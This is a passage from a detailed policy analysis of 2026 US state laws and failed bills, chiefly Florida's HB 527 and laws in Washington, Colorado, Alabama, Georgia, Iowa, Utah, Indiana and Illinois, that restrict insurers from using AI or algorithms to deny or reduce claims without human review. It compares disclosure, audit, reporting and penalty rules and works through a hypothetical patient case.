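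The bill probably didn't require a clinician because it also covered other kinds of insurance, and medical training doesn't help in assessing claims such as roof damage.

### Which claims it covered

HB 527 applied to most licensed insurers, including those that sell home and car insurance. *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), an analysis by Florida House of Representatives committee staff, lists the exceptions as reinsurance, title insurance, some marine and transport insurance, credit life and disability insurance, and policies issued and delivered outside Florida. In December a House subcommittee added workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations (HMOs) to the bill. Without that change, it would have missed a large part of the health insurance market.

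The staff also cited NAIC surveys in which 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used AI or planned to. Insurers used it in claims work to analyze pictures of accidents, estimate settlements and detect fraud.

HB 527 covered any denied or reduced claim, while the other states' laws mostly concern denials based on medical necessity. Under the bill, a person would also have had to make the decision to deny a claim because the plan excluded the service or the treatment was experimental. Because the bill applied to reduced payments, it also covered downcoding, which Arizona's law does not.

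But HB 527 referred only to claims and claim payments. It did not define "claim" and never mentioned prior authorization, which the laws in Arizona, California and Nebraska all cover. An insurer could have argued that a request to approve a knee operation is not yet a claim, so the bill allowed software to refuse it. This was a serious weakness, because a patient refused approval may never have the operation, leaving no claim for a person to review.

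The bill also could not have helped everyone whose case inspired it. At a February hearing, Cassel cited a class action against UnitedHealthcare, according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *Committee advances bill requiring human review before AI‑assisted insurance denials* (2026). If this was the lawsuit over nH Predict, the patients were in Medicare Advantage plans, which are subject to federal rules.

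### The missing word "algorithm"

The Florida House of Representatives' December version, *CS/HB 527* (2026), covered algorithms as well as AI and machine learning. It defined an algorithm as a mathematical process that uses "rules designed to give prescribed results", which included fixed-rule systems like Cigna's PxDx. The House Commerce Committee removed the word "algorithm" from the bill on February 26, 2026.

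According to Citizen Portal's summary, the reason was to avoid accidentally covering underwriting systems, which insurers use to decide whom to insure and at what price. That is a little puzzling, because the bill's rules applied only to claims, whatever software the insurer used.

Without the word, it is harder to say whether the bill covered a fixed-rule system. The remaining definition of AI included any machine-based system that can generate outputs, such as recommendations, that influence decisions. A program that compares two billing codes and marks a claim for denial arguably fits that definition. But an insurer could argue that the bill did not cover such a program, because legislators had deliberately deleted the term that best described it, and a court might well agree.

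Even then, the bill would have required a person to make each denial whether or not the insurer used AI, so an insurer could not have let fixed rules deny claims automatically. But the duties to analyze the claim independently and check the software's output would have applied only if the insurer used AI. An insurer that relied on fixed rules could have argued that its reviewers were free to sign denials in batches without studying each claim. Bradley's SB 202 still covered algorithms, but it never got a hearing.

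### Records, letters and fines

HB 527 would have required insurers to record who made each denial, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information that came from AI. The times would have helped regulators find careless reviews easily. A reviewer who recorded 200 denials within five minutes, for example, would have averaged 1.5 seconds per claim, too little time for any real analysis unless the reviewer had done the work earlier and entered the decisions together.

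The records would have been less useful for showing how often reviewers overruled the AI, because insurers apparently would have had to keep them only for claims they denied or reduced. If an AI system recommended 1,000 denials and reviewers agreed with 900, the bill would have required records of those 900 but not of the 100 claims that reviewers decided to pay in full. A regulator who saw only the required records could not have distinguished this insurer from one whose reviewers agreed with every recommendation.

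The bill would have required every denial letter to include contact details and an identifier for the reviewer. The bill as filed required the reviewer's name, but the subcommittee replaced it with the identifier. The letter would also have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Patients would have learned little from this statement, since even insurers that used no AI would have had to include it. A requirement to disclose AI use, which Texas senators cut from their bill in 2025, would have been more informative.

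HB 527 would have required insurers that used AI to describe its use in their claims-handling manuals, and regulators could have examined whether they were complying. DeSantis had proposed letting regulators inspect the AI model, but the bill did not expressly allow this. The omission might have made little difference, because Florida law already requires insurers to hand over all records related to an examination.

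HB 527 specified fines only for workers' compensation carriers. It would have let the state fine them up to $2,500 for each violation that wasn't willful, with a cap of $10,000 for violations arising from the same action. For willful violations, the limit was $20,000 each, with a cap of $100,000. If a regulator treated 1,000 willful violations as arising from one action, the maximum fine would have been the same as for five. For health insurers and HMOs, the state would presumably have relied on its general penalties, which include fines, restitution and the loss of an insurer's license.

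### The argument over HB 527

At the first hearing, in December 2025, hospital and doctors' groups supported HB 527 and insurance groups opposed it, according to WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025). Cassel called the bill "a clear and reasonable safeguard." The subcommittee approved it 18–0. According to Citizen Portal's summary, patient advocates and labor groups spoke for the bill in February. Michael Carlson of the Personal Insurance Federation, an insurers' group, said existing law protected consumers and suggested that regulators study insurers' use of AI first.

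Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, also opposed the bill. Its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) argued that the extra documentation, disclosure and manual review would reduce the efficiency that AI is meant to provide, slow claims and raise costs for businesses. House staff did not estimate the cost to insurers.

AIF was probably right about efficiency, at least for denials. The duties of independent analysis and checking applied only if AI had assisted with the claim, so an AI-assisted denial could have taken longer than one made without AI. The bill added no such duties for claims paid in full, so insurers could still have used software to pay valid claims within seconds. Supporters could reasonably see this as an advantage, because it would have kept AI from making small denials cheap while preserving its benefits for most customers. But people with doubtful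 claims might have waited longer for an answer.

### One bill from each chamber

The Senate passed SB 482 on March 4, with only two Republicans, Erin Grall and Don Gaetz, voting against it. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, refused to bring it to a vote. Perez said that the House and the White House were "on the same page" and that the federal government should set AI policy (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*).

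The next morning, the House passed HB 527 unanimously, so the failure of SB 482 doesn't show that the House opposed limits on AI in insurance. Perez's objection to state rules on AI evidently didn't extend to rules for insurers. The two positions can be reconciled because Congress has left insurance regulation mainly to the states since 1945, though Perez is not known to have made that argument.

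HB 527 then went to the Senate Rules Committee, where it died eight days later without a vote. The Senate's reasons are unclear. There was little time left in the session, and Bradley's companion bill had not moved. Caputo also reported that relations between the chambers were so bad that they had made little progress on the state budget. Opposition to regulating AI is unlikely to be the reason, since senators had just voted 35–2 for SB 482. The insurers' objections may have had more influence in the Senate, but there is no direct evidence of that.

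### The special session

DeSantis tried again in April, when he added AI to the agenda of a special session on redrawing Florida's congressional districts. Senate President Ben Albritton said the new AI bill would be identical to the old one (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*), so it too would have had no insurance rules. Nobody appears to have revived HB 527.

The House refused to consider the AI bill when the session opened on April 28. The Senate passed it anyway, 37–1 (WGCU, *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures*, 2026). Senator Grall cast the only vote against it because she thought it weakened protections for parents.

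Perez agreed with DeSantis that children needed protection, but he called AI a matter of national security that was "bigger than just one state" and cited Trump's executive order. Earlier that month, he had said that nothing in the order called for states to produce "50 different proposals". He expected Congress to act soon.

The executive order was a weak reason to block this bill, because the bill was mainly meant to protect children and the order excluded child safety laws from the preemption that Trump wanted from Congress. Anna Eskamani, a Democratic representative from Orlando, predicted that the federal government would not act, partly because of technology companies' influence, and so far it has not acted.

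DeSantis accused the House of siding with technology companies. He wrote on X that voters had elected Republicans to protect freedom from the "Big Tech cartel" and that it would be interesting to see House members campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

Trump's influence explains part of this split among Florida Republicans. Caputo reported that the Trump administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill. A pro-AI political committee had also given $5 million to Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman then favored to succeed DeSantis. Axios's *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* emphasizes DeSantis's declining power more. After he lost the 2024 presidential primaries to Trump, legislators could defy him without seeming disloyal to Trump's movement.

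The House's other votes suggest that Axios is at least partly right. The House rejected DeSantis's bill on vaccine exemptions on the same day as the AI bill, and it had already passed Cassel's AI bill unanimously. If the House had objected only to state regulation of AI, it probably would have done neither. Still, Perez gave separate reasons for opposing the vaccine bill, including concern about measles in schools, so a feud with the governor may not be the only reason the House refused the bills.

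### New leaders and the 2027 session

Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, became House speaker in November 2026. In April he had sided with Perez and hoped the federal government would "take the lead". When the new term opened on November 17, he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). Garrison and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, made AI one of their priorities for the next two years (Soule, 2026, *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*).

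Garrison's change of tone removes one obstacle to a new version of SB 482. The House already supported the insurance rules, so their prospects depend more on Boyd's Senate, where both insurance bills died. DeSantis, the best-known supporter of limits on insurers' AI in Florida, leaves office in January 2027.

No 2027 bill on insurers' use of AI had appeared in news reports by early December. This is weak evidence that none is coming, because the regular session does not begin until March. Any new bill will have to start again from the first committee, and its sponsors must decide whether to restore the word "algorithm" and whether to mention prior authorization.

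## The laws passed in 2026, from Washington to Alabama

Florida's bills failed, but eight other states passed laws in 2026 on how health insurers may use AI to refuse care or reduce payments. Four of the laws are in force as of early December 2026, three more take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois gave insurers another year after that. Maryland also passed HB 1563 in 2026, but it added no new rules on software. The effective dates in the table come from RISE.

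| Law | Takes effect | In force now? | Decisions it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Yes | Prior authorization |
| Indiana HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | Yes | Downcoding |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | Yes | Prior authorization |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Yes | Prior authorization |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 1, 2027 | No | Utilization review |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | No | Utilization review |
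| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | No | Prior authorization |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | No | Downcoding |

### Who may deny care in Washington

Washington's bill passed its final votes 49–0 in the Senate and 94–0 in the House. The Washington State Medical Association says it developed the bill with the state's hospital association and a surgeons' group (WSMA, 2026).

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional working within their scope of practice, deny a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Tina Orwall, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, said that "only physicians should have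 the power" to deny care, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). But the law doesn't require the reviewer to be a physician, or to work in the same specialty as the doctor who ordered the care.

The law partly makes up for this by requiring each denial notice to list the credentials, board certifications and specialties of the provider who "had clinical oversight" of the decision. A surgeon whose request for a knee operation is refused could point out in an appeal that a dermatologist oversaw the decision. But the notice doesn't have to name the provider or disclose whether AI played a part, and the person with oversight may not be the one who read the file.

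Washington's law sets separate rules for AI and algorithms. It defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, which excludes fixed rules written by a person. AI may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. Algorithms, which the law doesn't define, may process and approve requests but may not deny them on medical grounds without human review. An insurer therefore can't avoid human review of medical denials by using fixed rules, such as a lookup table, instead of AI. The law also expressly allows software to approve care by itself, a question California left open.

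These rules cover only prior authorization, so they still wouldn't apply to a system like Cigna's PxDx, which reviews bills after treatment. Washington does bar insurers from approving care and later deciding it was unnecessary, unless the approval was based on a material misrepresentation or the coverage itself was lawfully canceled. If an insurer breaks this rule, it owes interest of 1% a month on the claim, and the patient can go straight to an independent reviewer.

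Most of Washington's conditions on AI tools resemble California's. A tool must use the patient's history and circumstances and may not rely solely on a "group data set". Insurers must review its performance periodically, and the insurance commissioner may audit their policies for using it. Washington left out California's vague ban on causing harm. It also added "demographic data" to the history that a tool must take into account, which is a little odd because, although age and sex often matter medically, other demographic data could introduce the kind of bias that the law prohibits a few lines later.

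SB 5395 covers private insurers and health plans for public employees, but not Medicaid. The original bill would have covered Medicaid too, according to the Washington State Legislature's analysis, *SB 5395* (2025). The bill stalled in 2025 because of its cost to the state budget, and WSHA, the hospital association, then worked with legislators and state agencies to reduce that cost. Dropping Medicaid probably provided part of the saving. In the final text, the legislature states that low-income patients "deserve the same patient protections" and that it intends to include Medicaid's private plans "as soon as feasible".

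### Washington's figure on AI-aided denials

Since October 1, 2026, health insurers with at least 1% of Washington's accident and health premiums have had to report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that were "aided by artificial intelligence". They must also report their total requests, approvals and denials, and the share of decisions they made late.

Washington's law doesn't define "aided", so insurers may disagree about whether a program that only summarized the records counts, as they may in Maryland. Its definition of AI does exclude the simple form-checking software that could inflate insurers' answers in Maryland. The first report covers the previous plan year, which ended before the law passed, so insurers that hadn't tracked their use of AI in 2025 presumably had to estimate it.

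As in Maryland, even an accurate percentage of denials aided by AI is weak evidence of AI's effect without a count of AI-aided approvals. Suppose two insurers each receive 10,000 requests and deny 1,000, with AI aiding 900 of the denials at each. Both would report 90%, even if AI aided many more approvals at one than at the other.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of denials aided by AI | 90% | 90% |
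| Approvals aided by AI | 8,100 | 900 |
| Denial rate for requests handled with AI | 10% | 50% |
| Denial rate for other requests | 10% | 1.2% |

Both insurers would report 90%. At Insurer A, AI makes no difference to the denial rate. Insurer B denies half of the requests it handles with AI and almost none of the others. The tool may be too strict, or staff may use it only for requests that already look doubtful. A regulator would want to know about the difference in denial rates in either case.

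The commissioner can ask reporting insurers for more information and could start with the number of approvals that AI aided.

The public may not see the percentage of denials aided by AI. The commissioner must publish each insurer's totals for requests, approvals and denials, along with combined data on particular services and drugs. These requirements don't cover the AI percentage, but the law doesn't seem to forbid the commissioner from publishing it.

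### Colorado's disclosures and audit records

Colorado's House passed HB 26-1139 by 47–15 and its Senate by 32–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on June 2, less than six weeks after the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the state's broader AI law. The new law would be harder to challenge, because it prohibits discrimination by AI only where other laws already do.

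RISE calls the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) the broadest of the 2026 laws. It applies to insurers that use AI for utilization review, including through a vendor, and to the pharmacy benefit managers and private review companies that work for them. It also applies to Medicaid's managed care entities and the organizations that run Colorado's regional networks of behavioral health providers, but only when they review mental or behavioral health care. For example, the law would not apply to a Medicaid plan that used AI to review a knee operation.

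Each organization must give the relevant state agency a written account of its use of AI. It must identify the review functions for which it will use AI and where in the process it will do so. It must also describe the human oversight, including the reviewers' qualifications and whether a person must approve an adverse determination, and explain how it keeps audit information.

This is much more useful than a yes-or-no question about AI, because a regulator could use the disclosure to tell an insurer that uses AI to sort incoming forms from one that uses it to recommend denials. Maryland's hospitals wanted their state's reports to make the same distinction. But the law sets no schedule for updating the disclosure and doesn't require organizations to give it to patients or doctors.

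Colorado's audit rule could prove more important. AI systems must produce and retain "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records" that demonstrate compliance. Texas's inspection power doesn't include this requirement, and Florida's failed bill required records only of denied or reduced claims. A log of everything Colorado's systems recommend would include the cases in which a clinician rejected a proposed denial, so the regulator could calculate how often that happens. But the law doesn't say what a log must contain or how long an organization must keep it, so an insurer could try to comply with much less detailed records.

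Colorado's rule on denials is weaker than its rules on records. An insurer may not rely solely on an AI system's output to issue a denial based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. A competent licensed professional must review and approve the denial. The words "in part" stop an insurer from avoiding the rule by adding an administrative reason to a medical one. But while Washington lists what a reviewer must consider, Colorado requires the AI to take account of the patient's history and doesn't expressly require the clinician to do so. Other Colorado rules on utilization review may fill this gap.

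The approval requirement also refers only to "a carrier's denial", meaning an insurer's. The behavioral health organizations and Medicaid plans must disclose whether a person has to approve their denials, but this law doesn't clearly require that approval. The federal requirement that a person make each denial would still apply to Medicaid's private plans.

The same law bars insurers, Medicaid and the state's children's health program from paying for psychotherapy conducted by an AI system. Therapists can still use software for billing, records and video calls.

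### Alabama's annual certification

Alabama's law appears to be one of the strictest. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires a physician or another competent health professional to make every decision to deny, delay or modify a prior authorization request on medical grounds. The professional must be able to evaluate an AI system's recommendation in light of the patient's case. Insurers must certify each year that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset". California, Washington and Colorado forbid relying *solely* on group data, but Alabama's law omits "solely". Read literally, it would exclude almost any predictive model, including one like nH Predict.

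A later clause weakens much of this by letting an insurer satisfy the rules through an attestation by an authorized representative, based on "reasonable reliance" on internal policies, procedures and outside vendors. The clause covers the limits on data, the accuracy checks and even the requirement that a clinician make each denial. An officer who had never examined the software could apparently sign the attestation because the vendor said the software complied.

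The insurance department can still investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, such as denials that ignored patients' histories. The insurer has 30 days to respond, and after a hearing the department may order the insurer to change its procedures. An insurer would surely cite its attestation in its defense. The department could answer that the clause concerns paperwork and doesn't excuse misconduct. That seems the better reading, since the enforcement section would otherwise have little purpose.

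The department can fine an insurer only if its violations are frequent enough to show a general business practice, and the maximum is $5,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a large insurer. In such cases, the department may also suspend or revoke the insurer's license. That penalty is far more serious, but a regulator would hesitate to impose it on a company that covers many of the state's residents.

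Alabama's disclosure rule is also weaker than Dankwa (2026) suggests in *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions*, which describes it as a duty to tell policyholders about the use of AI. The law requires a "prominent written disclosure" in the insurer's policies and procedures, which few patients are likely to read.

### Georgia, Iowa and Utah

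The Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* lets AI "participate in decision-making processes", but AI may not issue an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review involving a clinical peer. The software may never override the peer's judgment. These limits also cover "other software tools", so they apply to a system of fixed rules whether or not it counts as AI.

An earlier draft from the Georgia General Assembly had a plain sole-basis rule, and RISE still describes the law that way. The later wording is better for patients because it requires a review with a clinical peer before every denial that software issues. But it doesn't specify how much the peer must do to "participate". Kay Kirkpatrick, the Republican senator and retired orthopedic surgeon who sponsored the bill, told WSB-TV that there should be "a human review of the information" before an insurer turns a patient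 down. BillTrack50 (2026) lists five Republican sponsors and one Democrat. The law imposes no explicit duty to tell patients or doctors about AI, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

Iowa's law allows AI to conduct the first review of a request but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it. A downgrade could mean approving a shorter hospital stay than the doctor asked for, which a rule limited to outright denials might not cover. A clinical peer or another qualified reviewer must make the decision, and people with suitable experience must take part in appeals. The insurer must send the doctor a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications but doesn't have to send one to the patient. Iowa requires no reports or disclosures about AI, so its regulator may find it hard to learn how much the AI's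 review influences the reviewer's decision.

Utah combines Arizona's approach with Nebraska's. As in Arizona, a person who denies a request on medical grounds must use independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". As in Nebraska, insurers must tell the insurance department if they use AI to review requests and say so on their websites. RISE reports that insurers must also publish statistics on approvals and denials. Arizona's regulator has no comparable way to find out which insurers use AI. Utah's disclosure requirement won't show whether a reviewer's judgment was independent, but it should at least help the department decide which insurers to examine.

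### Two laws on downcoding

Indiana and Illinois dealt with downcoding, which most other state AI laws don't clearly cover. It usually costs the doctor or hospital rather than the patient, which may explain why legislators took longer to address it.

Indiana's law prohibits insurers from using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has first reviewed the patient's record. Dankwa says the reviewer must be a human employee or contractor, which would allow a billing clerk to do it, but RISE says the reviewer must be a health care professional.

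The reference to medical necessity may be a bigger limitation. Insurers often downcode a bill because they think the doctor chose the wrong code, without questioning whether the care was necessary. The Arizona doctor's cat-bite bill seems to have been that kind of dispute, so Indiana's rule might not have helped him.

Indiana also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit a claim unless the provider, or someone else who helped prepare the claim, has reviewed it. This is a sensible response to the worry that hospitals' software steers bills toward more expensive codes, though a quick review may miss a code that is only slightly too high. Insurers must disclose when they use AI to downcode a claim or refuse prior authorization.

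Illinois's Transparency in Downcoding Act seems to fit the cat-bite case better. RISE reports that insurers may not use algorithms to bypass the billing information a doctor submitted, and that a person must check every downcoding decision against the American Medical Association's current coding guidelines. The rule applies to the choice of code, whether or not anyone disputes that the patient needed the care. Illinois's 2024 law already restricted automated denials, so the state will have rules for both practices from 2028. The new law exempts self-insured plans under ERISA.

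### Connecticut as a buyer of health coverage

On September 16, 2026, Connecticut announced rules for AI in the health plans it buys for public workers. The rules cover the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan, which together have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*, 2026). The Partnership Plan serves municipalities. Anthem, a private insurer, administers claims for both plans. It was also due to resume utilization management, the state comptroller's office said that February in *Comptroller Sean Scanlon, Anthem, and Quantum Health Announce Continued Partnership* (2026).

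Here Connecticut is acting as Anthem's customer, so it doesn't have to rely on its power to regulate insurance. It can make limits on AI a condition of the contract and hire another company if Anthem breaks them. Washington also protected its public employees, but needed a statute.

Private employers could copy Connecticut, because ERISA doesn't stop an employer with a self-insured plan from requiring the plan's administrator to have a clinician read every file before a medical denial. This may be the quickest way to protect some of the roughly 110 million people in self-insured plans. A large employer would have the bargaining power to insist on it, but a small one probably wouldn't. Self-insured employers also have a financial reason not to, since they pay their workers' claims and save money when the administrator denies them.

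Sean Scanlon, Connecticut's Democratic comptroller, wants the legislature to adopt similar rules for all state-regulated plans, according to Golvala (2026) in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*. Separately, the state's insurance regulator has proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims. Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI, Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

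### Bills that failed

Rhode Island state senator Linda Ujifusa, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to restrict AI in coverage denials. She told KFF Health News that insurers opposed it in 2025, and it didn't become law. Rhode Island isn't on RISE's list of states that passed such laws in 2026, so the bill apparently didn't pass that year either. Arizona, Texas and Nebraska all passed laws despite insurers' opposition, so that opposition can't fully explain the bill's failure.

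New Hampshire's HB 1406 died in 2026. It would have required a qualified health care provider to make each adverse determination and insurers to record whether AI had helped review a claim. Louisiana's Senate withdrew SB 246 on May 28.

The Louisiana bill would have barred an insurer that used AI in a denial from using AI again to review the appeal, according to a summary from the Louisiana Legislature. Patients could also have obtained copies of documents about the AI tools involved. The limit on appeals deserves another try, because an appeal is supposed to be a fresh look at the case, and a second run through the same model is likely to repeat the same mistake. But a total ban might slow appeals, and AI could sometimes find evidence in the patient's favor that the first reviewer missed.

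Pennsylvania's bills, HB 1925 and SB 1113, would have required a provider to review the patient's records, document the assessment and use judgment independent of the AI before denying care. They would also have required insurers to file an annual compliance statement, and the Senate bill would have let the state stop insurers that broke the rules from enrolling new members. Legislators set the House bill aside on May 5. Neither bill is known to have passed before the two-year session ended on November 30, so supporters will have to introduce new bills in 2027.

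The National Law Review still listed Oklahoma's HB 3675 as pending in July 2026, but the bill had very likely lapsed by then. Oklahoma's constitution requires the regular session to end by the last Friday in May, and unfinished bills don't carry over to a new legislature. The bill would have required a person to review each AI-assisted decision, without requiring that person to exercise independent judgment.

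### How many states have a law

Published counts range from about six states to more than 20, mostly because they measure different things. KFF Health News counted six in February 2026, before the year's new laws passed. KFF counted nine as of April 28, according to DistilINFO. That count was too early to include Georgia or Colorado, and it evidently left out Arizona, perhaps because Arizona's law doesn't mention AI. A tracker quoted by Axios found 21 states with health AI laws in 2025, but that total included laws on chatbots and other uses. Only about half a dozen of those states had laws on insurers. The 25 or more states that have adopted guidance based on the NAIC's model bulletin are another group.

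A reasonable count includes each state that has enacted a statute restricting health insurers' use of software to deny care or reduce payment, or requiring a person to judge each medical denial independently. It includes Arizona and states whose laws haven't taken effect. It excludes regulators' guidance, laws that only require reports, and rules for a state's own employee plans.

By that rule, 13 states had a law in early December 2026: Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Ten of them had one in force, and the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois counts once, because of its 2024 law.

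RISE also lists 13 states, but with Connecticut in place of Indiana. It mentions Indiana's law separately, possibly because that law mainly concerns downcoding, although the list includes Illinois's downcoding law. RISE doesn't say which Connecticut law it means. In September, Scanlon was still asking legislators to adopt rules for state-regulated plans, which suggests that Connecticut had no comparable law. If it did, the total would be 14.

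## What the laws share, where they differ, and what human review means

Nearly all of the 13 states with a law require a person to take part before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds. According to Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026), Texas and Maryland have more in common here than their politics would suggest. That is true of the basic rule, but the states differ much more in what regulators and patients can find out about a denial. The table compares five of the laws with Florida's failed bill.

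| | Who must decide a medical denial | What AI may do | Disclosure | Audit | Reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Physician or other licensed professional competent in the issue | Assist, but not deny, delay or modify care | Written policies, available on request | Regulators may inspect the tool | None on AI | Fine per violation, amount not set; willful violations by some plans are a crime |
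| Texas SB 815 | Physician, under older law | Assist, but not make a denial "wholly or partly" | None on AI | Regulator may inspect at any time | None on AI | None of its own |
| Maryland HB 820 | Physician in the same specialty, under older law | Approve care, but not deny, delay or modify it | Written policies, filed with the regulator | Regulator may inspect the tool | Quarterly, on whether AI was used in denials | None of its own |
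| Washington SB 5395 | Physician or other licensed health professional | Approve care, but not be the "sole means" of denying it | Reviewer's credentials in the denial notice; nothing on AI | Regulator may audit AI policies | Yearly share of denials aided by AI | None of its own for AI violations |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Competent licensed professional | Assist, but not be the only ground for a denial | Written account to state agencies | Systems must keep audit logs | No regular reports | None of its own |
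| Florida HB 527 (failed) | Person authorized to deny claims, with no medical license required | Recommend denials, but not be the only ground for one | Denial letter says AI was not the sole basis | Regulator could examine compliance | None; insurers keep records of denials | None of its own for health insurers |

Where a law has no penalty of its own, the regulator has to rely on its general powers over insurers.

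California, Maryland and Texas bar software from making a denial, while Washington, Colorado and Florida's bill bar it only from being the sole ground for one. These rules differ less in practice than in wording, because in most of these states a program can recommend a denial and a clinician can accept it, and the law gives regulators no way to tell whether the clinician thought about it. The requirements in the disclosure, audit and reporting columns matter more for checking this, and no state is strong in all three. Colorado has the best records, Washington has the most useful yearly figure, and Texas has the broadest right to inspect.

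None of the six measures, including Florida's with its standard statement, would require an insurer to tell a patient whether AI played a part in that patient's denial.

### One patient under four sets of rules

Suppose Ana, who is 58, breaks her hip and moves from the hospital to a nursing facility. Her insurer approves 21 days there. A predictive model then estimates that a patient like her needs 14. On day 12, a physician at the insurer who can see the estimate decides to end her coverage after day 14. Ana's own doctor wants her to stay all 21 days because she lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs to her apartment. The facility charges $450 a day, so the last seven days would cost her $3,150.

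Ana has some federal rights under almost any private plan. The Affordable Care Act based its minimum standard for private coverage on the Labor Department's claims and appeals rules for employer plans, as KFF explains. Under those rules, a plan that cuts short a course of treatment it has already approved must give the patient enough notice to appeal before the care ends. Someone other than the first reviewer must decide the appeal. Ana can also request, free of charge, the records the plan generated in making its decision, which arguably include the model's estimate. If she loses the appeal, she can go to external review.

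If Ana has a fully insured plan in California, the insurer must tell her doctor about the decision within 24 hours and give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The insurer can't stop the care until her doctor has agreed to a care plan that meets her medical needs, according to the text of the law in AGORA. This gives the doctor bargaining power to refuse, for instance, a discharge without home therapy. Ana is entitled to the clinical reasons and the criteria in writing. She could also complain to the regulator that the reviewing physician ignored the stairs, which are arguably part of her "individual clinical circumstances". The regulator could then inspect the model and fine the insurer, but a fine on a health care service plan goes into a state fund, not to Ana.

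In Texas, the denial notice must give the main reasons, the clinical basis, a description of the screening criteria and their source, and instructions for getting an independent review. If the notice cites the 14-day estimate, Ana has some evidence that an automated system made the decision at least "partly", which would be illegal. If the only reason given is that she has recovered enough to go home, she can't tell. Insurers can therefore reduce their risk of this kind of complaint by writing less about their software. Ana's best course would be to request an independent review to get her days back and to complain to the insurance commissioner, who can examine the software without needing proof from her.

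In Washington, the notice would list the credentials and specialties of whoever had clinical oversight of the decision. Ana's strongest protection comes from an older section on appeals, which the Washington State Legislature reprinted in the 2026 law. After completing the insurer's own appeal, she can ask for independent review while she is still in the facility, and the insurer must keep covering her stay until the reviewers decide. In an urgent case, they have at most 72 hours. The insurer must send them any documents it used to make the decision, so they may well see the estimate. They can also override the insurer's standard of medical necessity if they find it unreasonable. If Ana loses after three more days of care, she may owe $1,350.

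Washington's rules on AI may not help her. They cover prior authorization, which the law describes as a request made before the patient gets the care, and an insurer could argue that ending a stay already under way isn't prior authorization. Her appeal rights are the same whether or not that argument succeeds.

Finally, suppose Ana's employer pays the claims itself and hires the insurer only to run the plan. The state AI laws would then almost certainly not apply, even if the same physician had read the same estimate. She would keep the federal rights to notice, records, a new reviewer and external review. If she paid the $3,150 and sued, she could recover the benefits owed but no damages for how the plan had treated her, "no matter how egregious" its conduct, as the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz explains in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026). That limit also applies to most people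 whose employers buy coverage from an insurer. No state insurance department could examine the model for her. Her employer could, because it hired the insurer, but it would also save $3,150 if she went home.

In all four versions, the rights most likely to keep Ana in the facility are older than the AI laws and don't concern software. The AI laws are more useful to a regulator trying to find out how many other patients the insurer sent home on day 14.

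### How much review is enough

A physician made every decision about Ana, so an insurer could argue that it had complied with the human review requirement. Ana cannot know whether the physician spent twenty minutes or two seconds on her records.

This is the main objection to the state laws, and Schwarcz, who teaches at the University of Minnesota, has made it most fully. He told KFF Health News in February 2026 that most of the bills he had seen required a human to sign off on the software's proposal without specifying what that meant. In his essay that July, he pointed out that the statutes on physician review don't set how much time a reviewer must spend or which materials the reviewer must examine, don't protect a reviewer who disagrees with the software from retaliation, and don't provide a way to check any of this.

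His claim about the materials is a little too broad, since California and Washington both require the reviewer to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's circumstances. But the rest of his objection is still valid, because a reviewer can glance at a recommendation and claim to have considered it.

Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each, which shows how much the missing standard matters. The table shows the total time the same number of denials would take at slower speeds, and how many reviewers working 40 hours a week would be needed.

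| Average time per denial | Total time | Reviewers needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than one |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 72 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 hours | 216 |

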